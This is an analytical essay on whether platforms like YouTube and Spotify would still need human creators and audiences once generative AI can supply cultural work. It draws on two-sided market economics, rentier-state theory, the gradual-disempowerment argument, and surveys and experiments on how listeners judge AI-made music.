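# Creators and audiences: whom a platform filled by AI still needs

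## What does a platform need from creators, and what from audiences?

A cultural platform, such as YouTube, Spotify or Instagram, is a service that brings cultural work to an audience and decides what to show it. Creators make the work, some for pay and many for nothing, and audiences watch, read or listen. Until recently a platform needed both groups, because only people could make a song or a film that other people would sit through. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request, changes the creators' position but not obviously the audience's, since someone still has to see the advertisement or pay the subscription. A platform could therefore stop needing creators while still needing an audience. The effect on culture would depend on which of the two needs has kept platforms serving people.

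### The sides of the market

Economists treat such a business as a market with two or more sides. Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, describe a platform as a firm that enables dealings between groups of users and tries to get each group "on board" through its pricing. Their first example is the games console, whose maker has to attract both players, who will not buy a console without games, and developers, who will not write games for a console without players. Such firms commonly earn little or lose money on one side and recoup it from the other.

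Suppose a platform charges its two sides a total of *a* for each dealing between them. Formally, the market is two-sided if shifting part of that charge from one side to the other changes the number of dealings while *a* stays fixed. It is one-sided if the number of dealings depends only on *a*. With a sales tax, for example, it makes no difference whether the shop or the customer hands over the money, because the price between them adjusts. Viewers and advertisers don't negotiate a price with each other, so no price can adjust to offset a shift in charges. If a video site began charging viewers a cent for each advertisement and cut the advertiser's price by a cent, it would lose viewers.

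Most large cultural platforms have three sides. Creators supply work, audiences supply attention and sometimes a subscription, and advertisers buy the attention. In *The advertising-financed business model in two-sided media markets*, Anderson and Jullien (2016) describe the creators' contribution, the programme, as the "bait" for viewers, whose attention the platform sells.

YouTube's revenue for 2025 was more than $60 billion, according to *Q4 earnings call*, remarks to investors by Pichai, chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet. Tubefilter (2026), a trade publication, attributes about $40 billion of that to advertising, which leaves $19–20 billion for subscriptions. Subscriptions include YouTube TV and a package of American football, so much of that revenue has little to do with creators in the ordinary sense. But YouTube earns nearly all of its revenue because people watch.

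Some of the money then flows out again to the people who made the videos. YouTube pays creators 55 per cent of the net revenue from advertisements on the page where a video plays, and 45 per cent of the sum it allocates to them for Shorts, its short vertical videos. Subscriptions pay out less. By YouTube's own account, 30 per cent of net revenue from its Premium subscription goes into a pool for creators, who then receive 55 or 45 per cent of their portion of the pool. If subscribers watched nothing but long videos, creators would get 16.5 per cent of what Premium brings in. (Payments to music companies, and the cost of running and promoting the service, account for part of the difference.)

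A formula from Anderson and Jullien shows how differently creators and audiences enter the platform's accounts. They write the profit of a media platform as

profit = (*s* + *R*(*a*)) × *N*

where *s* is the subscription price, *a* is now the number of advertisements, *R*(*a*) is the advertising revenue per viewer and *N* is the number of viewers. *N* multiplies everything. Set it to zero and the profit is zero, however good the programmes. Creators do not appear at all, because Anderson and Jullien leave out the cost of programmes and set content producers aside to concentrate on viewers and advertisers. That is a simplification and no evidence that creators are dispensable. But it is easy to see where they would go if one put them back: better work raises *N*, and a payment to whoever supplied the work comes off the total. Neither change requires the supplier to be a person.

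### Why culture has needed people

The worry about culture is part of a wider hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles, even without a sudden seizure of power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed it in January 2025 and presented it that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that a government funded by taxes on AI profits, and no longer by its citizens' labour, has little incentive to represent those citizens. This resembles an older argument about rentier states, which live on income such as oil sales.

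The claim about culture is similar. A belief, a custom or a song lasts only if people take it up and pass it on, and one that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. Because culture depends on people, it has served them, at least roughly. In *Memetic Capture*, a workshop paper that builds on Kulveit's, Sahoo (2026) calls this a weak but real guardrail. It is indeed weak, since many cruel customs have lasted for centuries without killing off the people who practise them.

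Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove the guardrail by replacing people either as producers of culture or as consumers of it. Responses to their paper have tended to focus on one or the other. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, focuses on production. It grants that AI will probably dominate the supply of culture, but argues that people will dominate the demand for it as long as they hold most of the money. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* focuses on reception. Its title refers to a prophecy that led many of the Xhosa people of southern Africa to slaughter their cattle in the 1850s. The belief did not survive the famine that followed. The essay describes a hypothetical culture that spreads mainly between AI systems. Harm to people would no longer slow its spread, so there would be no limit to how bad for them it could become.

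If AI makes the songs but people still choose, repeat and live by them, a ruinous idea still loses its carriers, so the old limit on harmful ideas partly holds. It may act too late, because, as Sahoo points out following Kulveit and colleagues, AI can produce and test variants far faster than a society can learn to resist the harmful ones. Replacing people as the carriers of culture does more damage, because it removes the limit itself.

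Sahoo also identifies a third loss, which a platform could easily overlook: people's control over selection, the choice of which works reach which people. Selection comes between production and participation, the conversation with others through which people form their tastes and values. Recommendation systems already do much of the selecting. Sahoo argues that people can go on consuming culture while losing their say over what is there to consume. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements of this, but if Sahoo is right, keeping an audience may not be protection enough.

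### Dependence, and a worked example

A platform's need for a group can be defined more exactly as dependence, the share of its profit that the platform would lose if the group withdrew and the platform adjusted as well as it could. The adjustment is the most important part of this definition because the best adjustment changes with technology.

An imaginary platform earns 100 from advertisers and subscribers and pays creators 55, so it keeps 45 before other costs. The numbers are illustrative, though the payout matches YouTube's 55 per cent. If the creators leave and no AI is available, the platform has nothing to show and earns nothing. It loses the whole 45, so its dependence on creators is 100 per cent.

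Now suppose AI content is available at a cost of 5 and the audience likes it somewhat less, so revenue falls to 90. If the creators leave, the platform keeps 85, which is 40 more than before. Its dependence on creators has fallen from total to zero, so we can call it creator-independent. But if the audience leaves, revenue is zero and the platform loses all 85, so its dependence on the audience is still 100 per cent.

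In this example, the audience's dislike of machine-made work would save the creators only if it cut the platform's revenue by more than half. At 50, the platform breaks even on the switch, because subtracting the 5 that AI content costs leaves the original 45. In general, if creators receive a share *c* of the original revenue and AI content costs a share *k* of it, the platform gains from the switch if it keeps more than 1 − *c* + *k* of that revenue. This threshold rises from 50 to 60 per cent if *c* is 45 per cent, the Shorts rate, and to 88.5 per cent if *c* is 16.5 per cent, the Premium figure. A platform that pays creators a larger share therefore has more to gain by replacing them.

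The example leaves out a lot. Creators who leave usually move to a rival and take some of their followers with them, which would make the 90 far too high. A platform could also keep its stars and fill the rest of the feed with AI-generated content. And a company that faced these numbers would not wait for creators to leave. YouTube says it expects to pay creators more in 2027 than in 2026, which suggests its managers do not think the company faces them yet.

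The definition is also about groups, and a platform can depend heavily on a group while depending very little on any one member. The same announcement describes YouTube's success and that of the more than three million creators in its partner programme as bound together. But it also says that from 1 February 2027 a channel will share in revenue from Shorts only if it has had 10 million qualifying views in the previous 90 days, and newcomers who want a share of advertising and Premium revenue will need 8,000 hours of qualifying viewing in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days. YouTube will lose almost nothing if a small channel leaves in protest.

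For that reason, it helps to use a separate word, "constituency," for a group whose withdrawal would harm a platform enough that it must take the group's wishes into account. The platform must depend on the group, and the members must be able to leave together, or at least in numbers large enough to affect the platform's finances.

### Four combinations

Since AI might take over either role, there are four cases to keep apart.

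| Who makes the work | Who receives it | What the platform needs people for |
|---|---|---|
| Human creators | Human audiences | Both the work and the attention or money: the position of platforms before generative AI |
| AI | Human audiences | Attention and money only: the creator-independent platform of the example |
| Human creators | Machine audiences | The work only, as when people write material that AI systems read on someone's behalf |
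| AI | Machine audiences | Neither, provided that something other than human attention pays the bills |

The rows are extremes, and actual platforms will be mixtures. Most of the present argument concerns the second row, where *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* and the Xhosa essay disagree directly. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* relies on the spending power of the people who remain as an audience. The Xhosa essay replies that economic power doesn't help someone whose preferences have themselves been hijacked. Both can be right about a single platform, which may be unable to survive without its audience's money and may also strongly influence what that audience wants.

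### Needing a group and serving it

Responsiveness is how far a platform changes what it does when a group's wishes change. A platform can depend on its audience without being responsive to it. Anderson and Jullien's model shows why this is so even when the audience knows what it wants and the platform uses no tricks.

Each advertisement a free platform adds brings in more revenue per viewer but drives some viewers away. The platform adds advertisements until the percentage gain in revenue per viewer from the next one equals the percentage of viewers it would lose. That loss depends on where else viewers could go. In one standard version of the model, the percentage lost is γ*n*/*t*, where γ is how annoying viewers find an advertisement, *n* is the number of competing platforms and *t* is how strongly viewers prefer their own platform to the others. A platform therefore runs fewer advertisements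 when it has more rivals, and more when its viewers are strongly attached to it.

However many rivals a platform has, it still depends on its viewers, because it would earn nothing if they all left. In this model, though, its responsiveness to viewers comes from the few who are about to leave. Viewers' wishes also matter indirectly, through advertisers. Anderson and Jullien observe that consumers in such markets are valuable only insofar as advertisers want them. A platform therefore has much more reason to please the viewers advertisers will pay to reach than to please the rest.

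Kulveit and colleagues give a harsher picture of the same gap when they liken people in the extreme form of their scenario to "cattle in an industrial farm". A farm would go out of business without its animals, even though they don't run it.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues models only feedback that makes matters worse. People in it lose one role after another without resisting. Historically, he argues, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, and their demands included rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often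 highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. He doubts that the world will move smoothly in one direction, and expects different outcomes in the United States, Europe and China.

Jedlička disputes the step from "people lose their place" to "people do nothing about it", but not the claim about dependence. He does not argue that platforms will go on needing creators, or that a platform that stopped needing them would treat them just as well. He also concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

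The best reply on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues is that people can resist effectively only if they have something to withhold. A strike stops production, which hurts an employer only if it cannot get the work done otherwise. The screenwriters struck while studios still needed writers. If creators wait until a platform can earn 85 without them, a strike will cost the platform nothing. The objection then becomes an argument for bargaining early.

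That reply is stronger against strikes than against other forms of pressure. People a platform no longer needs as creators still watch and vote, so they can boycott it or push for a law. Sahoo doubts that boycotts and elections will be enough, because culture shapes the preferences people would use to notice that something was wrong. The screenwriters did notice a threat to their jobs, but Sahoo agrees that such a threat is easier to see than a slow change in taste. Most of Jedlička's examples also involve threats to jobs. They make it likely that creators will resist being replaced, but they are much weaker evidence that audiences, who lose no wages when a machine writes a song, would join them.

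## Which of the two losses does the comparison with rentier states require?

The comparison with oil states depends mainly on whether a platform still needs its audiences. A government can need people for their money or for their service, and the theory of the rentier state is mostly about money, which on a platform comes from audiences. The comparison seems at first to be about creators because a platform with AI no longer needs the people who used to fill it, just as a government with oil no longer needs its people.

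### Rent from outside

The theory of rentier states began with a 1970 study of Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi credits Mahdavy with the idea that a rentier economy relies on substantial rent from abroad. Rent here means income from owning something, such as an oil field, rather than wages for work or profit for taking a risk.

*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) sets four conditions. Every economy has some rent, but in a rentier state it must predominate. It must come from outside the country. Only a few people may be engaged in generating it, while the rest distribute or spend it. And the government must be its main recipient. A Belfer Center account of the region's economies (2026) keeps the conditions that rent comes from outside, takes little work and goes to the government. It also mentions an Emirati academic, Abdulkhaleq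 Abdulla, who disputes the label even for the Gulf economies that inspired it, arguing that they are now "post-rentier".

Beblawi calls it crucial that the rent comes from abroad. Landlords can live on rents paid at home only if the domestic economy produces enough to pay them, whereas rent from abroad can support a country that produces very little else. The condition that only a few people generate the rent has a different purpose, which Beblawi explains with tourism. A country that lives on tourists' spending, even if its climate or coast is what attracts them, is not a rentier state if most of its people work to earn the income.

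The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their government revenue, and no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force worked in producing and distributing it. Governments passed some of the money on. Kuwait's government bought land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with the market, and most citizens who wanted a government job got one. Beblawi argues that because people paid virtually no taxes, they demanded much less say in politics. He treats the link between taxation and representation as well known and doesn't test it.

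### From oil to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025 version) mentions rentier states in its discussion of governments. Its discussion of culture does not mention them and relies on the evolutionary argument about harmful ideas and the people who carry them. Anyone who applies the rentier-state comparison to a cultural platform is therefore extending it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens have had influence over states because states needed their labour, taxes and military service. A state funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes less, so it can act more independently of them. It can also spend the oil money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. The same could happen with governments funded by AI profits. They add that sharing those profits with citizens might not restore the balance, because citizens who live on state payments depend on the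 state but have no economic influence over it.

The same part of the paper contains an argument about soldiers and police that doesn't depend on oil. A government has to avoid antagonising its security forces or doing too much harm to the population it recruits them from, and individual soldiers and officers can refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Oil alone weakens neither, because an oil-rich government still needs people to serve in its army.

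The oil comparison is central to *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They argue that states, corporations and other powerful organisations look after ordinary people both because people bring in money and because they can affect who holds power. Governments build schools because educated citizens produce more to tax. Silicon Valley companies do their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor. AI that could replace human labour would be more like oil than the steam engine, since it takes enormous capital to develop, a few organisations would control it, and its owners could earn money without employing many people.

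Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies rose to shares like oil's, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Drago and Laine expect AI to do more damage than oil because an oil state still needs people to manage the industry, run the ministries and serve in the army, and AI and robots could replace all of them. This reasoning combines two arguments. The fiscal argument is that rulers neglect people whose money they do not need. The staffing argument is that rulers escape a restraint when they no longer employ people who could refuse to serve. An AI-powered state might stop needing taxpayers and staff at about the same time, so there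 is little reason to separate the two arguments when writing about states, but on a platform one loss can happen without the other.

### Who corresponds to whom

| In an oil state | On a creator-independent platform | Where the likeness breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | The company that runs the platform | The company cannot force anyone to stay or pay |
| Oil | AI-generated work | Oil earns money abroad, whereas the work earns nothing until somebody watches it |
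| Taxpayer | The audience | Viewers give attention or subscribe by choice |
| Official or soldier | Creators, now replaced | Creators do not carry out the company's orders, and they cannot overthrow it |
| Foreign buyer | Advertisers, at first sight | Advertisers pay to reach the audience |

The second row causes the most trouble for the comparison. AI-generated work is like oil in that a few people can supply a great deal of it. But a state sells its oil to outsiders, while a platform shows its songs and videos to its own audience to get their attention and money. Replacing creators also lowers a platform's costs rather than giving it a new source of income, as discovering oil does for a government. The closest equivalent would be a government that replaced its civil servants with software and went on collecting taxes as before.

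Beblawi's conditions give the same result. Before generative AI, a large platform resembled his tourist country, because its income depended on the work of a great many people. A platform that replaced them would meet the condition that only a few generate the income. It would also be the main recipient, since the revenue passes through its accounts. But the income would not come from outside as long as it depended on the people the platform serves. The platform would meet that condition, which Beblawi calls crucial, only if it no longer relied on its audience for revenue.

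Beblawi requires the income to come from outside because he wants to know whether a government could prosper while its own population produced very little. The corresponding question is whether a platform could prosper while its own audience gave it nothing. Viewers earn their money elsewhere, so all of a platform's income does come from outside as far as the company's accounts are concerned, but where the audience earned what it gives doesn't matter to this question.

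### The fiscal version

Paid creators are an expense for a platform, like a group that a ruler pays. A ruler who stops paying that group still needs taxes from others, so the fiscal version of the comparison can explain neglect of the audience only if the platform stops needing the audience's attention and money.

In some respects, replacing creators would make the audience matter more. The imaginary platform described earlier earned 100 and paid creators 55. With AI, it earned 90 and paid 5 for content. Suppose a tenth of the audience leaves. The platform with human creators loses 10 in revenue, but its profit falls by only 4.5 because it pays creators a share of revenue and now owes them 5.5 less. The platform with AI loses 9 in revenue, and if its content costs the same however many people watch, its profit falls by the full 9.

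On the other hand, that company could survive a much larger loss of revenue. If each platform has other costs of 30, the one with human creators starts losing money after its revenue falls by a third, while the one with AI can lose about 61 per cent. A partial boycott would therefore be less likely to ruin the company with AI, even though it would cost that company more. Which matters more to managers depends on whether they want to maximise profit or ride out a dispute.

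Advertisers complicate this because, like foreign buyers, they are outsiders, and on many platforms they provide most of the money while viewers pay nothing. But advertisers buy the chance to be seen by people, so they would leave if the viewers did, whereas the number of people living in Oman doesn't matter to a refinery that buys Omani crude. A useful test is whether the income would survive the population's departure, as oil income largely would with a small workforce and advertising income would not.

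A better comparison is with the money that migrant workers send home. Beblawi finds it hard to classify, because the worker earns it but to the country that receives it, it looks more like aid. When money from abroad goes to people and not directly to the state, he observes, governments court the people who bring it in with tax exemptions and other incentives, and soften their usual methods. A platform whose advertising revenue depends on viewers has a similar reason to court them, although it can do so and still exploit their weaknesses.

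A platform could get income from outside. Its owner could run it at a loss to gain influence and fund it from another business, much as a foreign patron supports a friendly government. Machine audiences with money to spend would be another outside source, if they ever became important enough. In either case, the fiscal version would apply in full, whether or not the platform still employed human creators.

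A wider definition of rent could include ordinary platforms, but the fiscal argument would not apply to them. Malik (2017) argues that research on Arab economies overstates the role of oil, and that rents should also include aid, remittances and the gains from government manipulation of the economy. By analogy, a platform that took a large cut because its users had nowhere else to go would be collecting a rent. But it would still need its audience, because it would make its money by overcharging them.

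The fiscal version does support a conclusion about creators. Drago and Laine's first reason for looking after people covers profits as well as taxes, and it would not apply to creators who no longer brought in more than they cost. A platform that didn't depend on creators would probably cut their payments, training and support, just as a company that no longer needed its engineers would stop doing their laundry. This doesn't show that the audience's culture would also get worse. That would depend on what the audience wanted and how well AI supplied it.

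### The staffing version

The staffing version of the comparison works even if the same people keep paying. Suppose a platform finds that faked footage of disasters keeps people watching. While people make the videos, somebody has to agree to fake a disaster, and some will refuse. An AI system will produce as much of this footage as the company asks for, unless its developer has trained it to decline. Losing human creators is therefore enough to remove the restraint that their refusals provided, even if every viewer stays.

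Creators, like soldiers, also come from the population their organisation deals with. They watch the platform, read the comments and have friends and children who use it. Kulveit and colleagues think a government has to be careful with the people its soldiers grew up with. A platform has some reason to be careful with an audience that includes its creators, and it would lose that reason if AI replaced them.

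But refusing gives a creator much less power than it gives a soldier. An army that refuses to fire can bring down a government within days, partly because the government has no other army. If one creator refuses to make a certain kind of video, it will make little difference to the platform, since thousands of others are looking for views. The platform doesn't even need to give orders, because it can reward the videos it wants with payments and recommendations and wait for people to make them. Only a refusal by a large share of creators, or by a few very popular ones, would affect what the audience sees.

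A small channel that cannot meet a platform's threshold for payment has less in common with an army than with the foreign workers Beblawi describes in the Arab oil states. They formed the core of the productive workforce but had no political rights. To practise many trades, they had to work under the name of a local sponsor, who took part of their earnings. As oil wealth increased between the 1960s and the 1970s, the restrictions on them tightened. These countries could hardly have managed without foreign workers as a group, but that gave the individual worker no influence, which should worry anyone who expects much from the staffing version.

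The company's own staff are a closer counterpart to the official or soldier than creators are. Engineers set the rules by which a recommendation system ranks videos, and moderators decide what to remove. Unlike creators, they carry out orders, and there are far fewer of them. They also know things the company would prefer to keep private. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about government, where officials apply the law with some discretion. A platform could replace all its creators and still employ engineers who would refuse to make the feed more harmful. If that power to refuse is what protects the public, a platform that kept its creators but automated its engineers might be more dangerous.

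So the staffing version shows that a platform that didn't depend on creators would be freer to decide what gets made. It doesn't show that the company would use this freedom against its audience, since it would still lose everything if the audience left. The AI-powered state that Drago and Laine imagine no longer needs the people who pay it or the people who serve it, while a platform that has replaced only its creators still needs its audience and the other people who serve it.

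### Unpaid creators

The division between those who pay and those who serve works less well for people who post without being paid. If a platform earns money from their work, they contribute to its income without receiving a share. In a state this would be a tax in kind, like the days of roadwork that peasants once owed. Military service, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the things states have needed from citizens, also falls on both sides of the division, because a conscript gives the state something of value and might refuse to fight.

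For this group, the fiscal version does apply to the loss of creators. A platform that no longer needed their free contributions would have one less reason to please them. Most of them also watch, however, and would continue to give the platform their attention. Someone who posts a few clips a year and watches every evening contributes far more as a viewer.

Unpaid creators are also the ones a platform has least reason to replace. The earlier threshold for switching to AI was 1 − *c* + *k* of the original revenue. If creators receive nothing, *c* is zero and the threshold becomes 1 + *k*, where *k* is the cost of AI content. Revenue would have to rise by more than the AI content cost, which means that audiences would have to prefer the machine-made work, or at least spend more time with it. Saving money is no motive when the work is already free. (Storing and checking millions of amateur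 videos does cost something, and a platform that could avoid this expense would have a slightly lower threshold.)

Amateurs are therefore safer from replacement than professionals, but this gives them hardly any bargaining power. They have no payment to negotiate over, and few belong to an organisation through which they could withdraw their work together.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

On the fiscal version of the comparison, a platform that obtained an outside income and no longer needed its audience's money would have less reason to serve that audience. The experience of oil states doesn't support the stronger claim that the platform would stop serving its audience.

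*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period but remained above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. A small circle around the president kept the oil wealth, and most of the population stayed extremely poor.

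The two countries differ in so many ways that the comparison proves little about causes. Oman's history is more informative, because its policy changed while its source of income stayed the same. Under Sultan Said, ordinary people gained almost nothing from the oil money that began to arrive in the 1960s. The 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. Said told British diplomats that Britain had lost India by educating its people. Meanwhile, a regional revolt in the south grew into a movement to overthrow the government, and a second group began organising in the rest of the country.

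In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Both Qaboos and the British believed development was necessary to prevent a revolution. School enrollment rose from 750 children in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Army spending also increased, since growing oil revenue could pay for both. Qaboos needed his subjects' taxes no more than his father had, but he was more afraid of what they might do, or at least drew a different conclusion from that fear.

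To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog estimated how oil states threatened by such movements would have developed without the threat, using data from countries that had not faced one. In the 15 years after a threat to the central government appeared, secondary-school enrolment in oil-rich states was about 15 percentage points higher than the estimate. Oil-poor states showed no clear difference. Secessionist revolts produced no consistent improvement either, perhaps because a government can't easily buy off people who want their own country.

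The result for secondary schools rests on nine oil-rich countries, and the effect appears when the threat comes from left-wing movements but not from religious or fascist ones. Such threats also don't occur at random, although the statistical methods reduce that problem. Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil states without a threat treat people worse than states without oil, but they expect that rulers who feel safe will usually neglect their people. Their evidence is therefore compatible with the fiscal incentive and shows that rulers' fear can outweigh it.

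Drago and Laine know this research and doubt that AI-powered autocracies would follow Oman's example. They argue that rulers who make concessions out of fear could withdraw them later, and that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. Oman is evidence against the first argument, because its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s and the government has kept providing generous services ever since. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes are hard to reverse once people rely on them. The second argument is stronger, because no oil state has yet been able to rule without fear of its own population.

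Drago and Laine put more hope in Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Norway needs its citizens' taxes less than most rich countries do, but it still treats its citizens well. However, it had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil. If platforms follow the same pattern, creators and audiences have another reason to bargain early.

The threat Qaboos responded to has no exact equivalent on a platform. Rebels wanted to take over his government, whereas dissatisfied viewers usually leave. If a company doesn't need their money, leaving won't hurt it, and viewers will have to rely on legislators, courts or public embarrassment. Organisation would probably matter too. Eibl and Hertog expect little lasting response to brief protests and limit their claim to movements with a permanent structure, which most online boycotts lack.

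Even a successful threat may bring only material benefits. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers prefer welfare to representative institutions because it lets them keep control of policy. Qaboos gave Omanis schools and clinics while continuing to rule as sultan. A platform under pressure could similarly show its audience fewer advertisements or charge them less, and still decide by itself what they see.

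## Do audiences want human-made work enough to keep creators necessary?

A platform may have cheap AI-generated work that its audience won't accept. If listeners refused every song a machine had made, a music service would need musicians as much as it needs listeners, because it couldn't keep its listeners without musicians.

A mild preference for human work isn't enough to keep creators necessary. In the earlier example, where creators receive 55 per cent of revenue and AI content costs 5 per cent, the platform gains from replacing them unless it loses at least half its revenue as a result. Audiences also can't act on their preference unless they know which work is human-made. Music offers the best evidence on both points, mainly because Deezer, a French streaming service, checks uploads for AI-generated tracks and publishes the counts.

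### What listeners say they want

Deezer has twice hired the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Deezer (2025) announced the first results in November 2025, and Wendel (2026) announced the second for the company a year later in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. The first sample included 6,791 music streaming users and the second 6,672. The 2026 figure for skipping AI music comes from Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026).

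| Attitude to fully AI-generated music | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents: want clear labels on it | 80% | 80% |
| Streaming users: want to know when a service recommends it | 73% | 72% |
| Streaming users: would like to filter it out | 45% | 41% |
| Streaming users: would skip it without listening | 40% | 43% |
| Streaming users: would listen at least once, out of curiosity | 66% | 61% |

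People who want AI music labelled are asking only for information, and about half as many want a filter. If all of the 41 per cent who want a filter cancelled their subscriptions to a service that offered only machine-made music, and everyone else stayed, the service would keep 59 per cent of its revenue. On the terms of the earlier example, it would have 54 left after paying for content, up from 45. More people would probably leave, because someone who doesn't mind a few AI songs might still object to having nothing else. But some of the 41 per cent would stay, since they give up nothing by ticking a box in a survey.

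Using AI more hasn't clearly made people like it more in music. Between the two surveys, the share of respondents who had used AI at least a few times rose by 12 percentage points to 84 per cent. Over the same year, the share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37 per cent. In Brazil, 61 per cent consider it valuable, so a platform might find it easier to replace creators in some countries than in others.

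In a separate survey, *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for an AI-generated equivalent. They did not actually have to pay anything, and the percentage does not measure how much more they would spend.

Deezer has a commercial interest in these results, because a poll in which most people want AI music labelled is good publicity for a company that labels it and licenses its detection software to other companies. According to The Insider's *44% новых треков на стриминговом сервисе Deezer созданы искусственным интеллектом*, Deezer advertises these tools heavily and wants them to set it apart from competitors. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, has credited its stance on AI with strengthening its reputation. This doesn't suggest that Ipsos got the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to what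 people do than to what they say in polls.

### Whether listeners can tell

The 2025 survey began with a blind test in which respondents heard three tracks and had to decide which were fully AI-generated. Newspapers have repeated the result, that 97 per cent failed, more than any other number from the survey. The figure is based on three clips of rock music, two AI-generated and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

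The 3 per cent pass rate is also worse than guessing, if passing meant judging all three clips correctly. Someone who tossed a coin for each clip would pass 12.5 per cent of the time, so something about these particular clips probably led respondents to the wrong answer.

A smaller experiment produced a similar reversal. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), some participants heard human and AI-generated pieces without labels and then said which was which. For calm music, 80.4 per cent thought the human piece was AI-generated and 76.5 per cent thought the AI piece was human-made. But for upbeat music, 56.9 per cent identified the pieces correctly.

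*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) tested whether listeners could tell a song by an independent artist from one made by an AI system. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners did no better than chance, but they could tell the songs apart when the two closely resembled each other. Few people ever play such similar songs side by side, so the random pairs are closer to how people hear songs on a playlist.

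People also tend to assume that work they like is human-made. Of the listeners in the unlabelled group who preferred the AI-generated calm piece, 94.1 per cent believed a person had composed it. Of those who mislabelled the calm music, 79.1 per cent preferred the AI piece, compared with 14.3 per cent of those who labelled it correctly. But the percentages fit a group of about 51 people, only seven of whom labelled the calm pieces correctly, so the 14.3 per cent may be a single listener.

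*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports the same link between liking a work and crediting it to a person, but doesn't establish which causes which. People might enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they might assume a person made it because it is so good. Either way, a platform that wanted to replace its creators would benefit, because it could leave the work unlabelled and let audiences decide for themselves who made it.

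Some people may already have AI-generated music in their libraries without knowing it. In the 2026 survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined in October from other services, and found at least one such track in 57 per cent of them. The two figures describe different people, so they don't show how many respondents were mistaken. Because a single track was enough for a library to count, the share could also be high even if AI tracks were rare. If they were scattered at random over libraries of 300 songs each, they would need to make up only about 0.28 per cent of all the songs to appear in 57 per cent of the libraries.

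### The same work under another label

Experiments can separate people's opinion of a work from their opinion of its author by showing everyone the same work and changing only the label. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set, with 16 preregistered experiments and 27,491 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis (2026), *Selling Advice*. Participants read creative writing produced with ChatGPT and rated it lower when they believed AI had written it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. Raj told PsyPost, in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the experiments do not measure how good AI writing is, because the text never varied.

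In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as written by a human, labelled as written by AI, or left unlabelled. The label had no reliable effect on how creative or original people found the story, how much they enjoyed it or whether they would recommend it. But people thought a story labelled as human had taken far longer to write. Those who thought more effort had gone into the story also enjoyed it more, even when it was labelled as AI.

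The two results are compatible. An experiment with about 85 people per label will usually miss a difference smaller than roughly four-tenths of a standard deviation, and an average penalty of 6 per cent could easily be that small. Together, the results suggest that readers mark down AI writing, but not by much.

Labels may raise listeners' liking for human-made music more than they lower it for AI-generated music. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners who believed they were hearing film or game soundtracks gave the music an average liking score of 3.15, compared with 2.89 for those who saw no label and 2.87 for those who saw an AI label. The soundtrack label therefore raised liking by about a tenth, while the AI label made almost no difference. Part of that increase may come from the prestige of soundtracks, which an unknown songwriter's demo lacks, rather than from human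 authorship. If this pattern of ratings holds elsewhere, a platform would lose little by disclosing that a track is AI-generated, and creators would gain more from a trusted label on human work than from a warning on AI work.

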